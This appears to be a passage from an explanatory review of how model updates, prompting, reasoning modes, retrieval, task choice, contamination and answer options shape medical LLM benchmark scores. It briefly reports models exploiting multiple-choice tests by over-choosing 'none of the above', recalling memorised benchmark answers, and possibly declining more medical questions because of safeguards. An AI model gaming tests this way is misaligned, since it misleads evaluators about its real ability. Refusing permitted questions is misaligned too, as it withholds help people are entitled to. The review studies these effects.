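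Such updates can come quickly. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card on September 22, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) documents an update to both 15 days later, on October 7. An update can also change the behaviour that a medical study measures. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default GPT-5 model to respond better to people in mental distress. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published more than three weeks later, the change cut unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. A team that collected answers on this subject throughout September and October would have averaged results from two quite different models.

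Outsiders can look for unannounced changes in a model by repeating the same questions. Mitul Gupta of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues tested four models this way every month from November 2023 to January 2024, with questions from a US exam for trainee radiologists. Health Imaging reported in *Experts highlight 'significant concerns' with fluctuating accuracy of popular large language models* that GPT-4 averaged 78%, Bard 73%, Claude 71% and GPT-3.5 63%. GPT-4's accuracy fell by around 8% over the period and Claude's rose by 3%, while the other two fluctuated.

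Because the questions stayed the same, only run-to-run variation could produce such changes by chance. GPT-3.5's answers on the radiation exam implied a run-to-run variance of about 0.07 per question. At that variance, a fall of 8 percentage points would exceed chance on a test of more than about 85 questions, but a rise of 3 points would need about 600. So GPT-4's decline may well reflect a change in the model or its settings, and Claude's rise could easily be noise. GPT-4's decline is still uncertain evidence, because the largest change among four models will tend to look meaningful even if it arose by chance.

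A service can also switch models from one question to the next. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, professional testers couldn't easily tell whether Fable 5 or a lesser model was answering them under the same name. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate to the lesser model was 100%. A score from such a test measures the service, which may be what a patient would get, rather than Fable 5 itself.

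Anthropic then withdrew the model, so for a time nobody could repeat the tests. It was evidently back by July 24, when Anthropic described it as its most capable general-access model. Companies also retire models routinely. When GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, OpenAI kept GPT-5.1 available to paying ChatGPT users for only three months, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 after “code red” Google threat alert*. Researchers can avoid this problem by testing a model with downloadable weights, such as the Llama-2 model used in the radiation exam study, and keeping a copy.

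### Do newer models always score higher?

Newer models usually score higher than older ones when the tier and configuration stay the same. But Claude Fable 5.1 scored 56.6 on HealthBench Professional, compared with 60.9 for the earlier Fable 5, according to figures Vellum reproduced. The 4.3-point drop is probably not due to chance, though it is only just above the cautious threshold of 4.2. Anthropic describes the newer model as its most capable, with better scientific reasoning. Fable 5.1 may have declined more questions because of its safeguards, or lost points for writing longer replies. The score alone can't show whether it gives worse medical advice.

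Other declines are so small that chance could easily produce them. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 45.9 on the same benchmark, while the older GPT-5 scored 46.2.

Comparisons across tiers are even less reliable. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 7.8 points lower than GPT-5 from 2025, a gap well beyond chance. The comparison assumes that Wizwand's figure for GPT-5 uses the same scoring. Instant models are made to reply quickly, so a newer one can do worse than an older model that reasons at length.

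Anthropic's releases also show that a model's release date is a poor guide to its capability. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, states that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which was already available. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, places that model below the company's higher tiers. A paper that tested "the latest Claude model" in either month may not have tested the most capable one.

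The scoring method sometimes determines which model ranks higher. On the original HealthBench, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-6 Astra 56.9 before OpenAI adjusted for response length. After the adjustment, Astra scored 58.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 56.5. OpenAI considers this benchmark close to the point where noise hides further progress, and recommends HealthBench Professional for comparing the best models.

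Even a model's developer can get its score wrong. OpenAI first reported a score of 63.4 for Astra on Professional, then corrected it to 64.7 after finding a mistake in its test setup. The 1.3-point correction is nearly a third of Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

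## How the model was prompted and set up

Prompting and setup can change the accuracy of the same model version by 20 points or more. Most settings do this by changing the text the model bases its answer on. An assigned role, a worked example or a guideline passage adds text to the prompt, and a reasoning mode has the model write more text before it answers. Temperature is an exception because it doesn't change that text.

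### Wording and assigned role

Rewording a question can change a model's answer. Epstein (2026) put 15 reworded questions to ten models in *AusClinBench*, a benchmark of Australian clinical rules. Consistency ranged from 67% to 93%, equivalent to 10 and 14 of the 15 questions. When Epstein challenged correct answers with a one-line follow-up, most models kept them, but one changed its answer 20% of the time. Both results are rough, because the scripts that produced them aren't part of the benchmark's own test program. Prompts can also dictate the form of the answer, such as a single letter, which became an issue in one triage study.

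Many researchers assign the model a role. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis* (2025), Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues tested the sentence "You are an experienced dentist" on ten models. The sentence contains no medical facts, but it may make a model more likely to produce the kind of text that specialists write. The researchers asked 28 true-or-false questions about antibiotics that prevent a heart infection after dental work, and they also gave all ten models passages from the relevant US guideline.

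Average accuracy over five runs rose in nine of the ten models. Grok 3 beta gained the most, from 74.3% to 90.0%, while DeepSeek Reasoner rose only from 83.6% to 85.0%. OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 81.4% to 79.3%, although, according to the abstract, the role helped every model. The average change was a gain of 6.4 points.

Rewthamrongsris and colleagues report that the gains were not statistically significant, but their test may have been unable to detect them. If they compared five runs with the role to five runs without it for each model, the Wilcoxon test they used can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, even when all five runs improve. Gains in nine out of ten models are hard to attribute to random variation between runs. Still, every model answered the same 28 questions, so the role may have helped with only a few of them.

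*Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation* (Patel, Khand and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies, describes this result as a rise from 83.6% to 90.0%. But the first figure is DeepSeek's accuracy without the role and the second is Grok's with it, so the difference does not measure the prompt's effect on any one model.

Assigning a model a role can also change which mistakes it makes. Güngör Us, Şahin Mantı and Kaya Mumcu (2026), in *How Reliably Do Large Language Models Reproduce Vital Pulp Therapy Guidelines?*, asked four models 26 yes-or-no questions about treatments that preserve the living tissue inside a damaged tooth, each with and without the sentence "You are an experienced endodontist" (a root canal specialist). A false positive meant accepting a statement the guideline rejects, which could lead a dentist to preserve tissue that is already dead. A false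 negative meant rejecting a statement the guideline supports, which could lead to an unnecessary root canal.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false-positive rate of 1.6% under both prompts, but its false-negative rate rose from 3.7% to 10.2% with the role. DeepSeek-V3 improved with the role, as its false-positive rate fell from 10.3% to 6.3% and it gave no false negatives. GPT-5's false-positive rate barely changed, at 15.1% without the role and 15.9% with it.

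Gemini's overall accuracy fell only from 97.4% to 94.4%, while its false-negative rate nearly tripled. But the evidence that the role caused this is weak. Judging from the percentages, Gemini's false negatives rose from 4 to 11 out of 108 answers. Those answers came from 12 questions asked nine times each, so a single question could account for all seven additional errors. No model's change in false positives or false negatives was statistically significant.

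### Worked examples and step-by-step instructions

A worked example is a solved case that the researcher puts in the prompt before the test question. The model tends to copy the example's answer format, length and style of reasoning. If the prompt tells the model to reason step by step, the model writes out intermediate steps, and its final answer then depends on those steps as well as on the prompt.

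Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, tested both techniques on 36 published cases that follow a patient from first symptoms to treatment. At each stage the models chose from a list of options, several of which could be correct. The improved prompt, based on a method called MedPrompt, contained three solved cases with step-by-step reasoning. The program asked each question with the options in different orders and combined the answers. One version used the three solved cases most similar to the test case, and another used three picked at random. The table gives accuracy in percent for three of the tasks.

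| Task | Model | Basic prompt | Random examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate steps | ChatGPT-4o | 61.8 | 57.4 | 58.9 |
| Immediate steps | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.3 | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| Immediate steps | Llama 3.3 70B | 62.2 | 70.2 | 74.1 |
| Diagnostic tests | ChatGPT-4o | 24.8 | 32.9 | 36.9 |
| Diagnostic tests | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.5 | 66.8 | 71.5 |
| Diagnostic tests | Llama 3.3 70B | 39.1 | 62.7 | 41.8 |
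| Treatment | ChatGPT-4o | 71.0 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| Treatment | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Treatment | Llama 3.3 70B | 72.8 | 69.5 | 69.5 |

With the basic prompt, the models did worst at choosing diagnostic tests, and this was the only task on which the improved prompt helped all three. On treatment, the same technique lowered ChatGPT-4o's score by up to 21 points. It also lowered scores on a fourth task, listing the diagnoses that doctors could not yet rule out, where ChatGPT-4o fell from 68.6% to 59.2% with matched examples and Gemini from 62.3% to 47.6%. Chai and Zomorrodi left out a fifth task, the final diagnosis, because the models were already right about 97% of the time.

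Matched examples did better than random ones in four of the nine rows, worse in four and the same in one. Chai and Zomorrodi suggest that closely matched cases may narrow the model's view, which would cancel out the benefit of their relevance.

The scoring rule may have inflated the gains on diagnostic tests. Accuracy was the share of the correct options that the model selected, and the formula as described doesn't penalize wrong selections. A prompt that led a model to order more tests would therefore raise its accuracy even if many were unnecessary.

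The small sample also makes these figures less reliable. Only 21 cases included a question about tests, and about six of those were used as worked examples, leaving about 15 for scoring. With the same basic prompt, Llama scored 50.8% on all 21 cases and 39.1% on the remaining ones. Removing about six cases therefore changed its accuracy by nearly 12 points, as much as many of the prompt effects in the table. The large gains on diagnostic tests are probably real, but differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. Because the examples, the reasoning and the reordered options were all introduced together, it's also impossible to tell from this experiment which of them helped or harmed accuracy.

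### Reasoning mode

In a reasoning mode, the model writes intermediate steps without being told to, because its developer trained it to. These steps are often hidden from the user. A higher reasoning effort generally produces more steps.

The KMed team at the Korean company NAVER tested several models with reasoning off and on in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026). In the table below, MedXpertQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions from licensing and specialty exams, and HealthBench Hard is a difficult subset of HealthBench. Each cell gives the score without reasoning, then with it.

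| Model | MedQA | MedXpertQA | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.9 → 96.3 | 60.5 → 62.3 | 67.9 → 69.2 | 38.3 → 42.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.8 → 96.4 | 52.6 → 59.5 | 62.4 → 66.5 | 38.6 → 36.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 84.7 → 95.2 | 30.0 → 51.4 | 41.4 → 46.3 | 21.3 → 23.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.1 → 94.4 | 53.9 → 58.6 | 37.9 → 42.0 | 23.0 → 23.8 |

The HealthBench scores aren't comparable with OpenAI's, because the KMed team used a different model grader and did not adjust for length.

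Reasoning added 21 points to GLM-5.2's accuracy on MedXpertQA but less than 2 points to Claude Opus 5's. It also changed the ranking of models on MedQA, where GLM-5.2 was 8 points behind Gemma 4 without reasoning and slightly ahead with it. The only score in the table that fell with reasoning was GPT-5.6 Sol's on HealthBench Hard, and that 2.5-point drop could be chance. If scores vary between cases as much as the last section assumed for HealthBench Professional, a difference on these 1,000 cases would have to be about 3 points to be larger than chance would likely produce.

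More reasoning usually helps less when a model already does well. In *Performance of GPT-5 Frontier Models in Ophthalmology Question Answering*, Antaki, Mikhail and colleagues (2025) asked 260 questions at several levels of reasoning effort. Accuracy rose from 95.0% at low effort to 96.5% at high effort for GPT-5, and from 77.3% to 83.1% for GPT-5 nano, the cheapest tier. Results for open models also vary. *MedMT-Bench* (2026) found that reasoning added 3 to 6 points on average for three models in long medical conversations, but *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) found a negligible effect for a Qwen model on two sets of exam-style questions.

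In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, Diyasena, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking 193 questions from a British exam for hospital doctors, three times each. Instant answered 94.8% correctly and Thinking 97.2%, so Thinking made about half as many errors (16 against 30). When they counted a question as correct if at least two of the three answers were right, Thinking did better on six questions and Instant on one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Instant and Thinking are separate models that users can choose in ChatGPT, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of reasoning in a single model.

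Reasoning can also interfere with other settings. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark on explaining medical images to laypeople, limited replies to 1,024 tokens. One Qwen model scored 61.5 without reasoning and 47.7 with it, partly because it used up the limit before writing anything for the patient. A higher limit might have prevented this drop. In *MedMCP-Calc* (2026), which tested the use of medical calculators, reasoning made numerical work more precise, but one of Qwen3-235B's tool-use scores fell from 38.3 to 30.6. The suggested explanation is that the model relied too much on its existing knowledge.

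### Retrieval and web search

A model without access to documents depends on what it learned in training, which may be out of date or from another country. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a chosen collection for passages that resemble the question and pastes them into the prompt. With web search, the model sends queries to a search engine and reads the results. In both cases, a correct answer depends on finding the right text and applying it correctly.

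Epstein separated these two steps by supplying the right text directly. The benchmark has 142 questions about matters such as which medicines the Australian government subsidises and when a vaccine is due. Each of 28 models answered every question twice, once without the governing rule in the prompt and once with it. Accuracy without the rule ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro. With the rule, every model scored at least 90% on the questions used for the comparison.

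Overall, a model got a question wrong with the rule, without it, or both in 791 cases. In 684 of these (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. In some of them the rule practically gave the answer away, but the share was still 81% on questions where the rule did not state a key value missing from the question. Only 26 answers went from right to wrong, no more than Epstein would expect from asking twice.

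Epstein calls this "retrieval at its best", since a real product may find an old rule or none at all. In July 2026, Epstein ran a more realistic test by giving ten of the models live web search. All ten improved, scoring between 84% and 95%. Without search, the same models range from 51.5% to 82.2% in the current results, though Epstein has since changed the scoring of some questions, which moved scores by a few points. Search reduced the gap between the best and worst model from about 30 points to 11. If a study reports only that it tested "Llama 4 Maverick", readers don't know whether the model could search, which matters more than the choice between most of these models.

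In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) gave five models 50 questions about a German guideline on mouth cancer, with and without five retrieved passages from it. They had intended to rely on grades from experts who did not know which answers used retrieval, but the experts could tell 98.5% of the time. So they put more weight on a model grader, Claude Sonnet 5, and on a record of which passages the program had retrieved.

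Retrieval raised the average grade by 0.64 on a 1-to-5 scale. The gains were 0.94 for Mistral Small 3.2, 0.86 for Qwen3 and 0.72 for GPT-OSS. DeepSeek and GPT-5 were already strong, and their gains of 0.36 and 0.30 were not statistically significant. But the share of answers that contained a false or invented claim fell from 42% to 4% overall, and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. Two teams with the same GPT-5 answers could therefore disagree about whether retrieval made much difference, depending on which measure they reported. The conditions favoured retrieval, because the reference answers came from the same guideline as the retrieved passages.

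Patel and colleagues found similarly large gains where the retrieved documents closely matched the questions. In one study, access to a European heart guideline raised ChatGPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 92.1%. Retrieval made results worse in other studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was less accurate with it on 2,000 hospital cases, and a German emergency department study found that it introduced formal errors into 23% of responses. Patel and colleagues rated 25 of the 35 studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, so the individual figures are uncertain.

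Web search doesn't reliably help either. In *PanCanBench* (2026), it made no significant difference to how well GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro answered questions about pancreatic cancer. One model described the phases of clinical trials correctly without search but left them out when it searched, apparently because new material took their place. A review of dementia care, *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, found two studies that tested better prompts or retrieval. Both reported gains in usability but not in clinical accuracy.

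These results are compatible. Retrieval helps most when the answer is a specific rule that the model can't supply on its own and the search finds it. It adds little when the model can already answer correctly, and it can lower accuracy when the search returns irrelevant text.

### Temperature

Temperature affects individual answers more than average accuracy. Suppose a model answers each question with one of two letters, and at a temperature above zero it picks the right one 60% of the time on one question and 40% on another. At temperature zero it always picks the likelier letter, so it always gets the first question right and the second wrong. Its average accuracy is 50% at both settings. Over a whole test, such gains and losses mostly cancel out.

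Chai and Zomorrodi tested their three models at temperature zero and at the default setting, running every case three times. ChatGPT-4o's accuracy on immediate steps was 72.0% at zero and 68.9% at the default. Llama's results differed by less than a point on the three tasks for which the paper reports both figures. According to the abstract, ChatGPT did better at zero and Llama at the default, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

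With some current models, researchers can't choose the temperature. Antaki and colleagues had to run Claude models at temperature 1, rather than the commonly advised zero, because the models' reasoning mode required it.

### The best configuration or the ordinary user's

Researchers disagree about which configuration makes for a fair test. Some look for the best one they can find, in order to measure the model's capability. Others copy what an ordinary user would do, in order to measure typical use. If A(c) is the model's accuracy under configuration c, and w(c) is the share of real questions that people ask under that configuration, the two quantities are

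capability = the largest A(c)

typical use = Σ w(c) × A(c)

Accuracy in typical use can't exceed capability, because an average can't be higher than its largest value. GLM-5.2 scored 30.0% on MedXpertQA without reasoning and 51.4% with it. If people used reasoning for one question in five, typical accuracy would be 0.8 × 30.0 + 0.2 × 51.4, or about 34%. A study of capability would report 51% and a study of typical use 34%, and both would be correct.

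The argument for testing a model in its best configuration is that a poor result from a careless setup doesn't show that the model can't do the task. A hospital that builds its own tool can choose the prompt, the documents and the reasoning effort. Antaki and colleagues looked for the GPT-5 configurations with the best accuracy and value for money. They tried 12 configurations on 26 of the 260 questions and dropped the three with minimal reasoning, which did worst. The main results leave out those three, although some users may get answers produced with little or no reasoning.

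Searching for the best configuration can also make a model look better than it is, because the highest of several scores is partly due to luck. For example, GPT-5 scored about 1.5 points higher at high effort than at low effort, a difference of about four questions out of 260, while the standard error of each score was about 1.2 points. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the configuration on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another. Even then, a better prompt may exist than the one they found.

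Diyasena and colleagues instead used ChatGPT's website with its default settings to learn what medical trainees would experience, but they couldn't see the company's instructions to the model or its other settings. Güngör Us and colleagues, who also used chat websites, warn that two identical questions may go to different underlying setups without any sign of it.

A team that sends a bare question through the programming interface may measure neither the model's best performance nor the chat product's performance. It hasn't searched for the best configuration, and it leaves out the instructions and tools that the chat product adds. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared the chat website with the programming interface on two general safety benchmarks. With search off, the website was less accurate on both. With search on, it was more accurate on one (84.4% against 80.6%)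 and slightly less accurate on the other (75.9% against 77.8%). So no fixed correction can convert one kind of result into the other.

Typical use also depends on the user. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues had ten dental students answer the endocarditis questions unaided and then, at least a month later, with DeepSeek Reasoner but no advice on prompting. Accuracy rose from 85.0% to 86.4% among the five postgraduates and fell from 82.9% to 79.3% among the five undergraduates. Neither change was significant. Both groups took more than 10 minutes on average with the model, compared with 8.4 minutes for undergraduates without it. Ten students are too few to settle whether the model helps, but the 83.6% it scored on its own can't be read as the accuracy of students who use it.

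In *Re*, a letter about that study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) argue that performance belongs to the whole "prompted system", including the retrieval and generation settings. On this view, an accuracy figure is incomplete unless the paper discloses its prompts and settings. A low score under default settings is good evidence about what users of those settings get, but weak evidence that the model can't do the task. A high score from a carefully tuned setup is weak evidence about what users get with default settings. Epstein's design avoids having to choose one setup, because it reports each model's accuracy on the same questions with and without the rule.

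## Which medical tasks are chosen

A model that answers nearly every licensing exam question correctly can still do badly on questions from real patients, so the choice of task has a large effect on the accuracy figure. Most researchers choose tasks that differ somewhat from a real consultation. In a review of 4,609 studies, published in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, Chen and colleagues found that 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated scenarios, and 1,048 used data from real patients. Only 19 were prospective randomised trials.

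The review also covers 1,046 direct comparisons between models and people. The models did better in 33% of them, but this share depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. The percentage would have been different if researchers had run more comparisons on exam questions, or recruited more students and fewer specialists. A narrow win on 20 questions also counts as much as a clear win on 2,000. Because 65.7% of the tested models came from OpenAI, the 33% mostly describes that company's models from 2022 to 2025.

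### Why some tasks are harder

The person who writes an exam question knows the diagnosis, includes the findings that point to it, and lists a few possible answers. An open-ended written case omits the list. A practicing doctor's question may leave out important details or have several acceptable answers. In a conversation with a patient, the model also has to work out what to ask, and the patient has to understand the reply and act on it.

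*Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025), a review of 39 medical benchmarks, found that leading models scored 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge and 45% to 69% on tests that imitate practice. It concludes that exam scores are a misleading guide to clinical readiness. But the two groups of benchmarks differ in difficulty and scoring as well as realism. One of the practice results, 60% on HealthBench, is a rubric score rather than a share of correct answers, and some exams are as hard as the practice tests. On the MedXpertQA exam, for example, the models in the KMed report scored between 30% and 62%.

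The review also cites a more direct comparison, in which diagnostic accuracy fell from 82% on written cases to 62.7% in dialogues with patients. This is better evidence that conversation itself makes the task harder.

Accuracy varies even from one exam to another. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, tested current models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Qwen 3.7 Plus scored 94.7% on MedQA, 87.8% on MedBullets (practice questions for the US exam), 83.8% on MedMCQA (from Indian entrance exams) and 81.6% on PubMedQA, which asks whether a study's abstract supports a conclusion. They cite human expert scores of 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. Whether a team reported that the model beats experts would therefore depend on which of those two sets it used.

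Accuracy also varies by task when the question format stays the same. *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 15 datasets, having them choose from listed options without reasoning first. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, averaged 80.1% on clinical judgment, such as choosing a diagnosis, but 60.0% on spotting errors and unsafe treatment, 58.1% on interpreting measurements and 54.5% on triage. Part of this gap may come from the number of options, since a guess is more likely to be right when there are fewer.

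Researchers also choose which part of a case to ask about. Technology Networks reported on a study in *JAMA Network Open* that tested 21 models on clinical cases. All of them reached the right final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did poorly on earlier steps, such as listing the diagnoses worth testing for. The three older models that Chai and Zomorrodi tested showed the same pattern, with nearly perfect final diagnoses but poor choices of diagnostic tests. Someone has already done much of the diagnostic work by the time a case contains all its test results.

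Models sometimes outperform doctors even on more realistic material. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* describes a study that compared a model with hundreds of physicians and found that the model did better on diagnosis, management and emergency department cases. According to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026), the emergency data came from real patients. But the model worked from charts that hospital staff had written, so it didn't have to question the patients itself.

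### The same systems on three kinds of test

Comparisons between benchmarks are more informative when the same systems are tested on all of them. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, published such a comparison in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026. Oermann is also the last author of the 4,609-study review. According to *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), the team tested three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) and two products for clinicians (OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI). All three general models now have successors.

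The first two tests were MedQA and HealthBench. The third used 100 anonymised queries that doctors had put to a GPT service at NYU Langone during their work. According to heise online's *Medicine*, twelve US physicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had produced them. Three physicians rated each answer.

The MedQA scores below come from heise online and the HealthBench scores from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

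| System | MedQA | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 |

Gemini led on MedQA and GPT-5.2 on HealthBench. On the doctors' queries, the three general models again did better than the two clinical tools.

The MedQA percentages are all multiples of 0.2, which fits a sample of 500 questions. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence would then be three questions, which could easily be due to chance. On HealthBench, the same two systems are 14.4 points apart. A hospital that looked only at MedQA would have little reason to prefer either system.

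The HealthBench scores are useful for comparing these five systems with each other, but they aren't comparable to the scores OpenAI reports. OpenAI's figures for later models on the original HealthBench are between about 50 and 58, far below GPT-5.2's 88.0. Oermann and colleagues had a panel of three AI models grade the answers, and they may also have used different questions or a different scoring rule.

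The makers of both clinical tools rejected the study. OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing that the general models had probably seen the benchmark questions in training. It also alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest. The company says the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product at their hospital, and that it refused. Oermann replied that the team stood by its results and had disclosed the relevant interests. UpToDate's maker objected that outsiders couldn't reproduce the set of real queries, and that the study had no rigorous clinical reference standard for judging the answers.

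The journal's peer reviewers had also raised the problem of training data, and the researchers added the 100 real queries in response. These came from inside a hospital, so models are much less likely to have seen them. The general models still did better, which suggests that exposure to the benchmarks doesn't fully explain their lead.

But the queries may have favoured general models in other ways. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved, told Spichak that general models write more fluently and conversationally, which would help them in an overall ranking by physicians. The queries also came from doctors who had chosen to ask a GPT service. Adam Rodman, a physician, uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as drug doses and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. If other doctors do the same, queries from a GPT service will contain more of the questions that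 general models handle well.

A later preprint found the opposite, with OpenEvidence ahead of the general models. OpenEvidence helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the physicians who rated the answers. An independent team would need to draw queries from several services to settle the question.

### Questions the model may have seen before

The dispute over training data is about a general problem called contamination. A benchmark is contaminated for a particular model if its questions or answers were in that model's training data. The model may then recall answers instead of working them out, in which case its accuracy figure will be higher than its accuracy on new questions.

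Suppose that a share c of the test items was in the training data, and that the model's accuracy is A_seen on those items and A_new on the others. The measured accuracy is

A = A_new + c × (A_seen − A_new)

If 40% of a test's questions were in a model's training data, and the model gets 95% of those and 80% of the new ones right, its reported accuracy will be 86%. Researchers usually can't correct for this overlap because developers rarely publish their training data.

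Nananukul and Kejriwal looked for indirect evidence of contamination by showing twelve models only the answer options and asking them to write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then judged whether each result matched the original question. In a check with known cases, it accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 mismatched pairs.

Qwen 3.7 Plus reconstructed 26.8% of the questions, GPT-5.6 Luna 25.9%, and the weakest model 9.3%. The top two models may not have memorised a quarter of the test, because a model can infer much of a question from its answer options, for example when all four are causes of chest pain in young people. Models that did better on the exams also reconstructed more questions (the correlation was 0.87), but this would be true whether the best models had memorised more or were better at inferring what a question was about.

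On average, the models were 7.4 points more accurate on questions they could reconstruct than on the others. If a model reconstructs a quarter of the questions, the effect on its total score, by the formula above, is 0.25 × 7.4, or about 2 points. Part of this small effect could arise because easy questions are also easier to reconstruct.

However, a model might remember which option was correct without being able to reproduce the question, so 2 points isn't an upper limit. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove a question was new to the model. Their result still makes it unlikely that most of the best models' exam scores come from questions they can recite. Each of the twelve models correctly answered, but could not reconstruct, more than half of all questions.

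The review by Cheverko and colleagues also suggests a modest effect, since accuracy depended little on whether the answers were likely to be online.

### What the answer options give away

Scores on multiple-choice exams can mislead because the answer options contain information. A model can rule out implausible options or recognise the correct one without being able to produce it unaided.

Nananukul and Kejriwal measured this by asking the same 2,576 questions with and without options. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each model lost between about 24 and 40 points. Lucky guesses explain part of the drop. If a model knows the answer to a share k of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, its expected accuracy is

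k + (1 − k) / 4

With k at 50.9%, this gives about 63%. Guessing therefore accounts for roughly 12 of the 31 points. Most of the other 19 probably come from partial knowledge that lets a model narrow down the list.

Some of the drop may also come from the questions. Many exam questions ask for the best of the listed options, so a sensible answer given without the list can differ from the answer key. If the correct answer is listed as "order an ultrasound" and the model recommends a blood test first, the grader will mark it wrong, although a doctor might accept it. Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the options from every question in the three sets, without screening out questions that made sense only with them. The 50.9% may therefore underestimate how often the models' free-text answers were medically reasonable.

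Removing the options also increased the larger models' lead over smaller ones from the same company, from an average of 10.1 points to 13.4. Accuracy dropped most for the two MedGemma models, which Google had trained specially for medicine. Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that such models depend more on the options, but on the MedBullets questions the smaller MedGemma's drop was close to average.

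In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option in 100 multiple-choice MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them. The researchers then compared six models on the original and modified versions of those 68 questions, prompting them to reason step by step.

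All six models did worse on the modified questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers out of 68 to 57 (92.6% to 83.8%), and o3-mini from 65 to 54 (95.6% to 79.4%). Llama 3.3 70B fell the furthest, from 55 to 29 (80.9% to 42.6%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each lost between 26 and 37 percentage points, though the paper's text and table don't match on which model lost how much. The published confidence intervals fit a set of 74 questions rather than 68, so they are only a rough guide.

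Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on both versions, because the medical facts are the same. They interpret the drop as evidence that models rely partly on familiar patterns of question and answer.

But the modified question is harder, even for someone who knows the medicine. A model has to determine that none of the remaining options is good enough, rather than just find the one that fits best, and an option that used to be second best is now the most attractive diagnosis or treatment on the list. The study had no human participants, so it doesn't show how far doctors' scores would have fallen. The drop is good evidence that MedQA accuracy depends on the correct answer being listed, but weaker evidence that the models don't reason.

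The two models that held up best, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only two reasoning models. Reasoning may have protected them against the change, or they may have tended to choose the new option, "none of the above," whether or not it was correct. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) tested models on non-medical questions where "none of the above" was correct 25% of the time. Reasoning models chose it 55.8% of the time and other models 30.1%. The reasoning models more often treated the question as a trick and assumed that "none of the above" was the usual answer to trick questions. In the experiment by Bedi and colleagues, it was the right answer to every modified question, so a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

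Du and colleagues repeated the replacement in October 2026 with newer models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, on a much larger set of 2,382 questions. Most still had trouble recognising that the correct answer was missing. All the models had to answer without reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how current models would do in a reasoning mode.

Simpler changes to the format had little effect on total scores. When Du and colleagues relabelled or reordered the options, Gemma 4 31B's average accuracy moved by less than a point. The model changed its answer on 3.5% of items after relabelling and 6.3% after reordering, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

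Changing the wrong options can affect accuracy more. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) used questions about medical images but withheld the images, then replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Accuracy fell in every model, even though the correct option should have been easier to spot. The models seem to have been using associations between the question and its usual set of options. Replacing a single wrong option with "Unknown" raised accuracy by about 5 to 8 points, apparently because the models dismissed "Unknown" and had fewer options left to consider.

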